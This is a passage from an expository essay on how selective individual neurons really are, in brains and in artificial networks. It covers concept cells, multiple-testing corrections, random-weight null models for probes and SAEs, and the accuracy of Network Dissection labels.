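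Bowers is right that a list of everything a neuron responds to does not refute this version of the theory. The estimate of 50 to 150 objects counts a response just above the threshold the same as one ten times as strong. But Bowers also once suggested that the 50 to 150 pictures might all show the same person. Plaut and McClelland point out that this cannot be right, because the estimate is of distinct people and things. His version is also hard to test unless its defenders specify in advance where the threshold lies and which things belong to the same category. Otherwise they can call any second response a weaker response to something similar.

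Asim Roy, an information systems researcher, goes further than Bowers. Roy (2013), in *An extension of the localist representation theory*, argues that grandmother cells are common because their essential feature is abstraction. He therefore counts cells that respond to whole categories, such as animals, faces or houses. This makes the claim easier to satisfy, since even a cell that responds to hundreds of animals qualifies. Roy also cites an estimate that 40% of cells in the medial temporal lobe represent things explicitly in this way. That is probably 40% of responsive cells, since the 51 invariant units in the Aniston study were 39% of the responsive units but only 5% of all those recorded.

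Barwich argues that the main fault of the grandmother-cell idea is that nobody made it precise. Researchers left open whether such a cell responds to one person or to a category, and whether it responds only to sight or also to sound and smell. She also argues that the term blurs differences between mechanisms, and that sparse coding explains selective responses without it. Roy (2020) replied in a commentary on her article that cells like the Aniston cell, usually called concept cells, meet every criterion for grandmother cells, because both kinds are selective and abstract and respond to a person whether shown as a picture or a name. He adds that a cell whose activity has a meaning of its own cannot belong to a population code, where by definition only the pattern across several cells has a meaning.

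Roy's last argument assumes that a cell's meaning holds beyond the pictures tested, which the experiments cannot show. A cell that responds only to Aniston during a session has a clear meaning within that session. But if it would also respond to 49 people and things outside the picture set, its firing alone would not identify any of them, and the brain would need information from other cells. The calculation for *a* = 0.5% shows that most responsive cells in a sparse population would appear to have a single meaning when tested on 100 pictures.

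### The neurons that stay silent

A test with few concepts makes individual neurons look more selective than they are, but it also misses selective neurons. If every neuron responded to 0.1% of concepts, a test with 100 concepts would miss 90% of the neurons, and if each responded to only 0.01%, the test would miss 99%.

Recent recordings illustrate both errors. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026) tracked 1,415 units in 17 epilepsy patients. Each patient saw 100 to 150 pictures in the morning. The team picked up to 12 that had evoked responses and built a short story around them, which the patient learned before sleeping. The patient saw the chosen pictures again in short screenings that evening and the next morning. Of the 1,415 units, 339 responded to at least one picture. The team set aside 25 that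 responded to more than one, leaving 314 "selective" units. Of those, 86 also responded to the written name of what their picture showed, and the team called these concept cells.

The counts of "selective" neurons seem to come from the short screenings, where responding to exactly one picture out of 12 is a much easier standard than one out of 100. If the 12 concepts were chosen at random, neurons that each responded to about 1.4% of all concepts, or 140 in 10,000, would produce the same share of one-picture responders (93%). The actual pictures were not random, so this is only an illustration, but it shows how little we can infer from the 93% about untested concepts. The response to the written name is a different and stronger kind of evidence. It shows that a unit does not depend on the look of a particular photograph, but not that the unit responds to nothing else.

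The remaining 1,076 units are not evidence against selectivity either. As Niediek and colleagues note, any of them might have qualified as a selective neuron or a concept cell if the patient had seen its preferred concept. A silent unit might also have no preferred concept. The 86 concept cells are 6% of the units recorded, but we can't infer from this how common concept cells are in the region.

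Magyar and Collins tried a model in which most neurons never respond to anything, but it predicted fewer units with exactly one response than were observed. When they let those neurons respond to about one concept in a thousand, the discrepancy disappeared in the hippocampus. At least some neurons that look unresponsive are therefore probably very selective, although the method cannot identify them.

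### More inputs, but usually only the top ones

Researchers can test an artificial network on far more inputs than they could show a patient. If the network is small enough, they can test every possible input. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, trained networks to sort strings of 500 ones and zeros into ten classes and recorded every hidden neuron's response to every string in the dataset. They looked for neurons whose activations for one class did not overlap with their activations for any other strings.

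Usually between 0 and 10% of the hidden neurons met this standard, so perfect selectivity is not always an illusion caused by untested inputs. But the members of each class in these experiments shared a block of ones, which gave the network an easy shortcut. When the researchers randomly erased around 40% of that block, the perfectly selective neurons disappeared.

Researchers can't test a language model on every possible sentence, so their choice of dataset matters in the same way as the choice of pictures shown to a patient. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual BERT neurons, using several datasets drawn from sources such as Wikipedia, books and Quora questions. A neuron's top sentences often had an obvious theme within one dataset but a different theme in another. A researcher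 with only one of the datasets would have given the neuron a simple label and had no reason to doubt it.

Bolukbasi and colleagues gave two main reasons for the illusion. One is that each dataset covers only a small part of the language, so a neuron that responded to both recipes and chess moves would look like a chess neuron on text from a chess forum. The other is that BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the most extreme sentences in a dataset along any direction tend to resemble one another, even if the direction mixes many neurons. A common theme among ten top examples is therefore weaker evidence than it seems. They recommended testing every proposed label on several datasets.

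Even a broad dataset does not help much if researchers look only at the few examples that activate a neuron most strongly. In *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, Oikarinen and Weng (2024) measured how much of a neuron's effect on the network comes from those examples. They took ResNet-50, an image classifier from 2016, and set its neurons to zero one at a time. For each image, they recorded the change in the network's accuracy and in its loss (the measure of error that training minimises), and combined the two into a single effect. They then ranked the images by how strongly each had activated the neuron and calculated the share of the total effect that came from the top-ranked images. If all images mattered equally, the top 10% would account for 10% of the effect.

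| Images that activate the neuron most | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last block of layers | Share of effect, all neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 images) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 images) | 0.3% | 2% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 3% | 14% | 10% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

The top 100 images have about eight times as much effect per image as the average, so they are a reasonable place to start. But they account for only 1.5% of the neuron's total effect, and MILAN, a well-known program for labelling neurons, uses only the top 15. Oikarinen and Weng add that images in the lower range are often very different from those at the top, as with AlexNet's butterfly neuron.

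Their measure probably overstates how much the lower range matters somewhat, because it adds up the size of every change regardless of whether the neuron helped or hurt. Thousands of tiny changes that would largely cancel out therefore count in full. Even so, the top 10% of images matter far too little for a label based on 15 images to be a safe summary.

Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a neuron by a weighted sum of up to ten concepts, such as one weight for "dog" and another for "pet". A program chooses the concepts and weights that best predict the neuron's activation across the whole range of images, and they test the prediction on a separate set of images. On one of their two measures, these descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from existing methods.

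People can also judge descriptions over the whole range, but this is expensive. If a concept appears in one image out of 1,000, most random samples of 180 images will not contain it. *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used importance sampling to cut the cost about thirtyfold compared with a uniform sample. Raters saw more of the images likely to affect the score, and their answers were then weighted to correct for the uneven selection.

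They used this to compare five labelling methods on 100 randomly chosen neurons in each of two image models, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. They scored each label by the correlation between the neuron's activation and the presence of the labelled concept. The best method averaged only between 0.10 and 0.25, depending on the model and how the researchers combined the ratings. A correlation of 0.25 means the label accounts for about 6% of the variation in the neuron's activation.

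A low correlation does not prove that a neuron lacks a main theme, because raters' mistakes lower these scores and a yes-or-no judgement cannot reflect how strongly a neuron activates. But one-concept labels seem to leave out a good deal. In an automated version of the test, weighted combinations averaging 4.7 concepts per neuron reached a correlation of 0.38 on ResNet-50.

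## How many selective neurons would appear without any real selectivity?

Testing a neuron on more concepts makes researchers less likely to miss one it responds to, but also makes chance matches more likely. Suppose a researcher tests all 2,560 neurons in the CLIP layer that Goh and colleagues studied against 1,000 concepts each, for a total of 2.56 million tests. If the researcher accepts every match with a p-value below 0.001, meaning that luck alone would produce so strong a match less than once in 1,000 tests, about 2,560 matches will pass even if every neuron responds at random. About 63% of the neurons would have at least one of these matches, so the researcher could report that most neurons in the layer match a concept.

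Searching for the best match also inflates scores. Researchers usually label a neuron with whichever concept scores highest, and the highest of 1,000 scores is high partly because of luck. A noise neuron's AUC averages 0.5. If a concept has *n* examples and there are far more inputs without it, the standard deviation of the AUC is about 1/√(12*n*), which is 0.09 for ten examples. The highest of 1,000 such scores is typically a little over three standard deviations above the average. The table gives typical results for noise neurons tested on 100,000 images.

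| Examples of each concept | Best AUC for one neuron, 1,000 concepts | Best AUC in a layer of 2,560 neurons |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.79 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 1,000 | 0.53 | 0.55 |

With ten examples per concept, a typical noise neuron would have a plausible label, and the best neuron in the layer would look convincing enough to illustrate a paper, but neither would look convincing with 1,000 examples. The total number of images matters much less than the number that show the concept, so chance matches can still mislead a researcher who tests rare concepts on a huge dataset.

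Large samples create a different problem, which is that even a very weak preference can be statistically significant. With 1,000 examples of a concept, an AUC of 0.53 is significant at the 0.001 level if the researcher tested only that concept. A neuron with that score may well have a real preference, but one far too weak to reveal much about the input.

### Correcting for the number of tests

The simplest protection is held-out data. If researchers choose each neuron's label on half of the images and score it on the other half, the noise neuron's 0.79 falls to about 0.5. This also leaves only one test per neuron, so a threshold of 0.001 would let through two or three false matches in the layer instead of 2,560. Held-out data does not help with a flaw that both halves share. If every dog in the dataset stands on grass, a neuron that responds to grass will pass as a dog neuron in both halves.

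Another approach is to demand stronger evidence with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the acceptable risk of making even one false match by the number of tests. To keep that risk at 5% over 2.56 million tests, a match needs a p-value below 0.00000002. That takes an AUC of about 0.55 for a concept with 1,000 examples, but about 0.92 for a concept with ten. The correction therefore misses many neurons with a real but moderate preference for rare concepts.

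Researchers who survey a whole layer can usually tolerate a few false matches if they know roughly how many to expect. The false discovery rate is the expected share of false matches among the accepted ones, and controlling it means keeping that share below a limit. Suppose 10,000 matches have a p-value below 0.001. Chance would produce about 2,560 of them, so roughly a quarter are false. If the threshold is lowered to 0.0001 and 5,000 matches remain, chance would produce about 256 of them, so about 5% are false. The standard method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, finds the loosest threshold that keeps this estimated share below a chosen level, such as 10%.

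### The dispute over number neurons

These corrections all deal with chance, but selective neurons can mean less than they seem to for other reasons too. A dispute about neurons that respond to numbers shows how easily researchers can confuse the causes.

Monkeys have neurons that respond most to a particular number of items. Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder (2019), in *Number detectors spontaneously emerge in a deep neural network*, looked for similar units in an image network trained only to recognise objects. They showed it 336 pictures of dots and other shapes, with 16 different numbers of items between 1 and 30. Each number appeared in seven pictures in each of three styles. One style used dots of random size, another kept the total area and density of the dots constant, and the third used various shapes spread over an equal area. A unit that responded to the amount of ink rather than the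 number of items should therefore respond differently across the styles.

They examined 37,632 units in the last convolutional layer, counting each of the 49 positions of its 768 channels separately. They counted a unit as number-selective if an analysis of variance, a standard test for differences between group averages, found a significant effect of number (*p* < 0.01) but no significant effect of style and no significant interaction between the two. 3,601 units (9.6%) met this criterion. Each responded most to one number and less to numbers further away, much as the monkey neurons do. For almost a third, that number was 1.

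Zhang and Wu (2020), in *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, repeated the analysis with more pictures.

| Pictures per number and style | Pictures in total | Number-selective units |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 336 | 9.6% |
| 20 | 960 | About 2% |
| 80 | 3,840 | None |

Zhang and Wu also gave the network random weights and repeated the original test. This untrained network had even more number-selective units, 12.8%, with similar response curves. They concluded that the original result was an accident of testing so many units with so few pictures.

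Chance is a poor explanation for these figures, though. If a unit's responses had nothing to do with number, the test would still find an effect of number about 1% of the time. That rate does not depend on how many other units the layer has. It does not fall as researchers add pictures either, because the test adjusts for the sample size. Noise should therefore produce about 370 number-selective units in every row of the table. Nasr and colleagues found nearly ten times as many, and Zhang and Wu eventually found none. (The 1% is approximate, since the test assumes bell-shaped variation and many activations are exactly zero. Shuffling the numbers among the pictures and repeating the analysis would give the true rate.)

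The requirement that style has no significant effect probably explains the fall. A test with few pictures can easily miss a small effect, and the criterion then counts that effect as absent. Suppose a unit responds strongly to number but also slightly to style, with the variance between styles equal to 2% of the unit's remaining random variance. The test would miss the effect of style about 60% of the time with 336 pictures, about 7% of the time with 960, and almost never with 3,840. The unit's response to number is the same throughout, but with enough pictures the unit no longer counts as number-selective.

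Zhang and Wu's other experiments fit this explanation. They trained a network of the same design to name the number of items in pictures of all three styles, which rewards it for ignoring style. About 60% of its units still met the criterion with 100 pictures per number and style, so a larger sample does not disqualify units whose responses really do not depend on style. When they tested this network on pictures in which the items varied 50% more in size, it still named the right number 64% of the time, compared with 6% for guessing, but none of its units met the criterion. A network can therefore be fairly good at recognising numbers without having any units that this criterion counts as number-selective.

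In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity* (2025), Brandes, Groot and Alhama found the same mismatch with 16,000 images of everyday objects such as bottles and doughnuts. They trained some networks to recognise the objects, some to recognise how many there were, and some to do both.

| Training task | Number-selective units out of 37,632 |
|---|---|
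| Objects | 147 (0.39%) |
| Number | 19 (0.05%) |
| Both | 71 (0.19%) |

The networks that had learned about number recognised it well, but the one trained only on number had the fewest selective units. Brandes and colleagues suggest that these networks represent number through patterns across many units, which may be right, but their counts are weak evidence for it. All three counts are below the 370 or so that noise alone would produce, so the criterion must be rejecting units for some reason other than a lack of response to number. The obvious candidate is sensitivity to the image set, though units that never activate may account for some of the shortfall.

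If neither luck nor an abstract sense of number produced the original 9.6%, the units may have responded to something correlated with number. The three styles rule out some visual cues but not all. For example, if the total area of equal-sized dots stays constant, the total length of their outlines still grows with the square root of the number of dots. Brandes and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Chapalain, Thirion and Eger that gives some support to this explanation. Units that seemed number-selective on dot pictures did no better than chance at identifying numbers in realistic images. Number could even be read more accurately from the rest of an object-trained network when those units were left out.

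This also weakens another part of the original evidence. Nasr and colleagues trained a small network to tell, from the responses of their 3,601 units, whether two pictures showed the same number of items. It was right 81% of the time on new pictures, compared with 50% for guessing. The units must therefore carry information related to number, but other units in the layer might have worked just as well.

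### Selectivity in untrained networks

Noise would produce far fewer number-selective units than 12.8%, although Zhang and Wu thought it absurd that a network with random weights could have any. The units of an untrained network still compute something from each picture, and the result can vary with the number of dots.

Kim, Jang and colleagues (2021) instead treated this as a discovery, and argued that a basic number sense can arise from a network's layered wiring without any learning. They proposed that a number-selective unit combines inputs that rise with number and inputs that fall with it. If the rising inputs level off at low numbers and the falling inputs drop only at high numbers, their sum is highest in between. But when Nasr and colleagues silenced all the units in their trained network that steadily rose or fell with number, about as many number-selective units remained. The mechanism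 may therefore differ between trained and untrained networks.

In *A visual sense of number emerges from divisive normalization*, Park and Huber (2022) took the result as a sign that repeated convolution (applying the same filter across the picture) and pooling (summarising neighbouring responses) can by themselves reduce the influence of properties such as size and spacing. *Emergence of Emotion Selectivity in Deep Neural Networks* reports, in its review of earlier work, that untrained networks can also contain units that respond selectively to faces.

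Training still seems to change how units respond to number, in ways that a count of selective units doesn't show. In *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, Nasr and Nieder (2021) found number-selective units in an untrained version of their network, but those units mostly preferred the lowest and highest numbers, and their responses were more variable than in the trained version. *Visual number sense for real-world scenes shared by deep neural networks* (2023) reports that, for photographs of real scenes, groups of units represent number differently in trained and untrained versions of AlexNet.

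A null model is a comparison system that is known to lack the property in question and goes through the same analysis. An untrained network is one example, but the right null model depends on the claim being tested.

| Comparison | What stays the same | What it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the concept labels among the inputs | All activations | Luck across many tests |
| Give the network random weights | Architecture and inputs | Selectivity that needs no training |
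| Shuffle the trained weights within each layer | Also the mix of large and small weights | Selectivity that depends only on that mix |
| Randomise the later layers of a language model but keep its word embeddings | What the model represents about each word by itself | Selectivity already present in the embeddings |
| Randomly rotate a layer | All the information in the layer | Selectivity that any set of directions would show |

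Shuffling the labels or testing on held-out pictures would not have ruled out the number-selective units in the untrained network, because those units do respond differently to different numbers of dots. Only a comparison with random weights shows that training was unnecessary. Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) used a stricter version of this comparison in *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*. They shuffled the weights of a trained AlexNet within each layer and still found units tuned to particular numbers.

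Comparing a trained network with an untrained one that has random weights also accounts for neurons that look selective by chance, since both networks go through the same number of tests. But if the two have similar shares of selective neurons, the comparison doesn't show whether chance or architecture is responsible. One random network is also too few, because the share of selective cells varied widely from one network to the next in the simulations of randomly connected cells described earlier.

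Selectivity without training counts as real if the question is what a unit responds to, since an untrained unit that reliably responds to five dots is selective for five dots. But if the question is what a network has learned, only selectivity beyond what an untrained network shows counts.

### Dead salmon in language models

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The usual analysis, which tested a great many places in the salmon's brain without correcting for the number of tests, found some that seemed to respond to the photographs.

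*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem and a harder one. In its simplest demonstration, a BERT model with random weights processes 300 sentences from film reviews. Many directions in its activations correlate with whether the sentence is positive, at *p* < 0.05. A correction for multiple tests should remove these correlations, as it would have removed the false positives in the salmon.

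Such a correction doesn't remove the harder cases. To detect them, the paper compares a trained network with *B* random versions of it. If *k* of these score at least as well as the trained network, the p-value is (1 + *k*)/(1 + *B*). The lowest possible p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05, with 20 random networks and 1/101, about 0.01, with 100.

The scores in these experiments come from probes, which are simple classifiers or regression models trained to predict a property from a layer's activations. The scores measure what a whole layer contains rather than what individual neurons do, but the same comparison would work for a neuron's AUC.

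| Property | Model | Compared with guessing | Compared with 100 randomised networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of film reviews | BERT | Every layer is much better | No layer is significantly better |
| Part of speech | BERT | Every layer is better | Only the middle layers are significantly better |
| Latitude and longitude of places | Pythia-160M | Every layer is much better | The final layers are significantly better |

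The random networks do well because the input already contains much of the answer. A random BERT gives each word an arbitrary list of numbers, but the list for "terrible" still differs from the list for "wonderful". Averaging the activations over a sentence preserves some information about its words, which a probe can learn to associate with negative reviews. A probe can also often predict part of speech from the word alone, because many words are nearly always the same part of speech.

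In the experiment on places, the random versions of Pythia kept their trained word embeddings. A probe on the embeddings alone explained about 45% of the variation in the places' coordinates. This fell to about 38% after the random layers and rose slightly after the trained ones. The trained model has therefore learned something about geography, but most of the information the probe finds in its later layers was already in the embeddings.

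The sentiment result shows that a probe doing better than guessing is weak evidence that a network has learned a concept. Neurons that seem selective for a concept tied to a few particular words also need to be compared with neurons in random models. BERT may still represent sentiment, since the probes learned from only about 900 sentences at a time, and the trained model's advantage over the random ones grew in the later layers, though it didn't become significant.

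*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also cites Heap and colleagues (2025), who found that sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce apparently interpretable features even from transformers (the type of network behind most language models) with random weights. An SAE is a model trained to reconstruct a layer's activations using a few active features from a large learned dictionary, and many researchers study these features instead of neurons. One likely reason for the result is that text itself has a sparse structure. A feature that is active only on the word "Paris" is easy to interpret, and a random transformer keeps enough information about each word for an SAE to find such a feature. An interpretable feature, like an interpretable neuron, can therefore reflect the text more than anything the model has learned.

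### Statistical guarantees for labels and features

Some recent methods put numbers on the uncertainty of a label. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, calculate how far a neuron's measured score can be from its true score when researchers search many concepts. For the AUC, with *N* inputs, *m* candidate concepts and a concept that appears in a share *ρ* of the inputs, the margin of error at 95% confidence is

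√( ln(2*m*/0.05) / (2*ρ*(1 − *ρ*)*N*) ).

For one concept with 1,000 examples among 100,000 images, the margin is 0.04. Searching through 1,000 such concepts raises it only to 0.07, because the margin depends on the number of concepts only through its logarithm. The rarity of each concept has a much larger effect. With 100 examples per concept the margin is 0.23, and with ten it is 0.73, which is wider than the entire range from chance to perfect performance. These are worst-case margins, and the actual inflation for noise neurons is less than half as large in the case with 1,000 examples.

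Yan and colleagues simulated a concept that appears in one out of 1,000 inputs and found much larger errors in AUC and recall than in precision and IoU. Accuracy, the share of inputs on which the neuron and the concept agree, had the smallest error, but that isn't a reason to prefer it, because a neuron that never fires would be 99.9% accurate for this concept.

The same team measures how stable a label is by bootstrapping. They draw 100 new datasets from the original images with replacement, so some images appear several times and others not at all, and label the neuron again on each one. They then collect the labels, starting with the most frequent, until they have a set of plausible labels that covers at least 95 of the 100 runs. On ResNet-50, labels from Network Dissection were more stable than those from CLIP-Dissect, a method that uses CLIP to match neurons with words. CLIP-Dissect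 also gave more abstract labels, such as "fostering".

Yan and colleagues prove a lower limit on the probability that the set contains the right label, but only if that label is among the candidates and beats all the others by a clear margin. A noise neuron or a polysemantic one may have no right label, but the method will still return a set for it. The proof treats the 100 runs as independent, although they all reuse the same images, so the stated probability is probably too high.

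*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses artificial decoys called knockoffs to test a separate question, whether a feature carries any information about a concept. Each feature gets a decoy that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own to the concept. A classifier then learns to predict the concept from the features and decoys together. A useful feature should get a larger weight than its decoy, while a useless one should get a larger or smaller weight about equally often. The number of features whose weights fall below their decoys' by a given amount therefore estimates how many useless features exceed their decoys by that amount.

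Enkhbayar applied this method to the 512 most active of 32,768 SAE features in the small language model Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labeled by sentiment. With the false discovery rate set at 10%, the method selected 129 features that scored above their decoys by at least a threshold margin. At most 11 features can have scored below their decoys by that margin or more.

The guarantee requires decoys that match the joint distribution of the real features. Enkhbayar built them as if the features followed a bell curve, but SAE features are zero on many inputs and never negative, so the true error rate could exceed 10%. The 10% limit also applies to the average over many repetitions, not to these particular 129 features.

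The method can't establish Enkhbayar's conclusion that the other 75% of the features carry no real information about sentiment. It limits false discoveries but not missed ones, and it tests whether a feature adds information beyond the other 511. If two features both track negative reviews, the method may select only one of them, as can happen with sentiment neurons under an L1 penalty.

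## What share of neurons in image models match a concept?

To find the share of neurons that match a concept, researchers have to score every neuron in a layer, or a random sample of them, against a long list of concepts. The share depends heavily on the test. In the fifth layer of AlexNet, 76% of the channels passed a test reported in *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017), but only 4% passed another by Gale and colleagues.

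### How Network Dissection works

Bau and colleagues merged five collections of labelled images into a dataset called Broden, which covers 1,197 concepts. These range from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes, and each appears in at least ten images. For objects, parts and materials, people had outlined the region showing the concept, while labels for textures and scenes apply to the whole image.

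The method processes each channel in five steps:

1. Run all the images through the network and record the channel's activation at every position.
2. Find the threshold that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map of activations to the size of its image and mark the region above the threshold.
4. Calculate the IoU between the marked regions and the regions labelled with each concept, adding up the areas over all images that have labels of that type.
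5. Give the channel the concept with the highest IoU, and call it a detector of that concept if the IoU is above 0.04.

Bau and colleagues compare networks by counting "unique detectors", the number of different concepts with at least one detector. Ten channels that all detect lamps count once, so the number of channels that match a concept can be higher.

### The 194 channels in AlexNet

The layer-by-layer counts describe an AlexNet that Bau and colleagues trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts.

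| Layer | Channels with an accepted human description | Of those, accepted Network Dissection label | Both, as a share of the layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 (59%) | 37% | 22% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 (49%) | 56% | 28% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 (64%) | 54% | 35% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 (67%) | 59% | 40% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 (76%) | 71% | 54% |

The count of 194 channels in the fifth layer comes from human raters, not from Network Dissection and its 0.04 threshold. In earlier work, raters looked at the image patches that activated each channel most and wrote a short phrase to describe them. The 194 are the channels for which other raters agreed with the phrase.

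Bau and colleagues checked their automatic labels on these channels. They showed raters 15 images per channel, with the most active patches highlighted, and asked whether the label described most of the patches. In the fifth layer, raters accepted 71% of the automatic labels, compared with 91% of the human-written phrases. About 54% of the layer's channels therefore had both a description and an automatic label that raters accepted.

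*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017), an extended version of the work, breaks down the 194 by type: 114 objects, 23 textures, 21 scenes, 16 parts, 12 colours and 8 materials. In the first layer, by contrast, 55 of the 57 were colours or textures.

Gale and colleagues obtained their much lower figure from an AlexNet trained to recognise objects. They showed volunteers 100 synthetic images per channel, optimised to activate it, and asked whether the images had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80% of the volunteers said yes for only 4.3% of the fifth-layer channels. This test excludes colours, textures and materials, but removing those from the 194 still leaves 151 channels, or 59% of the layer. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the synthetic images, the stricter agreement threshold and the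 training task.

Bau and colleagues list an AlexNet with random weights among the networks they tested, but they don't give a count of its concept detectors in the text. They do report that detectors of objects and parts began to appear after about 10,000 training steps of 256 images each, or roughly one pass through the training set. Most object detectors therefore seem to require training, unlike the number-selective units found in untrained networks.

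The training task also affects which detectors appear. Networks that learned without human labels, for example by putting video frames in order, had many texture detectors but few object detectors. One that learned to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, presumably because it never received colour as input. Individual neurons also matched a wider range of concepts than random combinations of neurons did, since randomly rotating the scene network's fifth layer left 80% fewer unique detectors.

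### How much overlap is 0.04?

Each channel's marked regions cover about 0.5% of the total image area. If a concept covers a share *c* of that area, an IoU of 0.04 means that the marked regions and the concept overlap on 0.04 × (0.005 + *c*) / 1.04 of it. The table shows what this implies for a channel that only just counts as a detector.

| Share of image area that shows the concept | Share of the channel's marked region that shows the concept | Share of the concept's area that the channel marks |
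|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 5% | 23% |
| 0.5% | 8% | 8% |
| 2% | 19% | 5% |
| 10% | 81% | 4% |

For a concept that covers 0.5% of the image area, 92% of the region the channel marks shows something else, and the channel misses 92% of the concept. For a common concept, most of the marked region is correct, but the channel misses nearly all of the concept. A concept that covers more than 12.5% of the area can't have a detector, because even a channel that marked only that concept would have an IoU below the 0.04 cutoff.

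The threshold is much stricter as a test of whether a match is due to chance. A channel that marked random positions would have an expected IoU below 0.005 for every concept, so a channel that passes probably has some real association with its label. But that association may explain only a small part of what the channel responds to.

Gale and colleagues tested 49 channels that Network Dissection had labelled as bus detectors. The channels came from one layer in each of three networks, two versions of GoogLeNet and one of VGG-16. For each channel, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most, out of 100,000. For the median channel, only 8 of the 100 showed a bus. The best channel had 58, and nine channels had none.

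Buses made up 0.3% of the photographs, so 8 in 100 is still about 27 times the rate expected by chance. All the channels had a higher average activation for buses than for other images. Some photographs with another label may contain a bus in the background, which would make the channels look slightly less selective than they are. These channels do respond to buses, but most respond more strongly to something else.

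The 14 channels with an IoU of 0.04 or 0.05 had a median of only 2 buses among their top 100. One channel with a higher IoU of 0.11 had none. Some newer networks have closer matches. Zhou and colleagues found bus detectors with an IoU above 0.25 in ResNet and DenseNet.

The label also depends on the activation threshold. Zhou and colleagues describe two channels that matched paintings and horses when the threshold kept only the top 0.5% of activations. With a looser threshold, both matched the colour brown.

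### Richer labels

A fixed list of concepts can make the measured share of matching neurons too low or too high. Zhou and colleagues note that their method misses channels that respond to something not on the list, such as the corner of a room. It can also miss a channel for something narrower than any label, such as the leg of a wooden stool, because the overlap with "chair" would be too small. A channel may also count as a match when its label is only the closest available. Raters described one fourth-layer channel as responding to windows, but Network Dissection labelled it "chequered".

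Mu and Andreas (2020) addressed part of this problem with compositional explanations, which combine Network Dissection's labels with logical operators, as in "water or river". The best score can't fall, because the search still includes every one-concept label. If a channel has an IoU of 0.04 with one concept, adding a second, separate concept with "or" raises the score when the channel marks more than about 4% of the second concept's area. Since the channel marks 0.5% of all image area, it only has to mark the second concept's area at about eight times its average rate. There are also more than 700,000 possible pairs of concepts.

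More channels will therefore pass any fixed threshold, but this does not mean that more are selective for one concept. A combination of concepts may describe a single theme that the list has no word for, or it may join unrelated things. If it joins unrelated things, the better description is evidence that the neuron is polysemantic.

Other methods avoid the fixed list: MILAN writes a free description of a neuron's top images, and CLIP-Dissect can choose from any list of words. In *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested how well such labels predict what activates a neuron. They used a text-to-image model to generate images from each label, then measured what share of the images put the neuron's activation in the top 1% of its values on ordinary photographs. For a label unrelated to the neuron, that share should be about 1%. The table gives the results for the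 layer before the output in ResNet-50.

| Method | Possible labels | Generated images that strongly activate the neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Network Dissection | Broden's concepts | 45% |
| MILAN | Free text | 46% |
| CLIP-Dissect | Broden's concepts | 55% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3,000 common words | 58% |

All four results are far above 1%, so the labels capture something about the neurons. A larger vocabulary helped little. The 3,000 words raised CLIP-Dissect's result by three percentage points here and lowered it by one in a ResNet-18 trained on scenes. With the same concepts, CLIP-Dissect scored ten percentage points higher than Network Dissection, but the two methods also used different images to find the labels.

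Ji and colleagues' own method averaged 86%, but this figure leaves out the least successful cases. The method first discards neurons whose strong activations do not stand out clearly from their typical ones, then discards labels that score below average on the generated images. Without the second step, the average was 73%. That step is still useful for catching wrong labels. For one neuron in a ResNet-18, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The neuron activated strongly for 26% of the images generated from the first label and 98% of those generated from the second.

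### Which scores notice a bad label?

These surveys use different measures, and sanity checks by Oikarinen and colleagues show what each one can miss. The table shows how often a neuron's score fell, as it should, when they deleted half of the concept's labels (too narrow) or added wrong ones (too broad). Precision here is the share of a neuron's firings that are on the concept. Oikarinen and colleagues call this "recall" and call the table's recall "precision", so the table gives their names in brackets. The last column measures how well the scores rank correct labels above incorrect ones, where 1 is perfect and random guessing is close to 0. It comes from a different test on neurons whose correct label is known, mostly because training assigned each one a class.

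| Measure | Where it is used | Score fell when the concept was too narrow | Score fell when the concept was too broad | Ranking of known labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IoU | Network Dissection | 94% of neurons | 100% | 0.81 |
| Precision (their "recall") | Raters judging top images | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Recall (their "precision") | Ji and colleagues' generated images | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| AUC | INVERT | 53% | 100% | 0.76 |
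| Correlation | Weighted combinations of concepts | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |

IoU works well for choosing between labels. This does not justify the 0.04 threshold, because a measure can rank labels correctly even when the best one describes the neuron poorly.

The count of 194 channels is more open to error, because it relies on people judging whether a phrase fits a channel's top images, and a phrase that is too broad can fit them all. Testing a label with generated images can fail to catch one that is too narrow, because the images may still activate the neuron every time.

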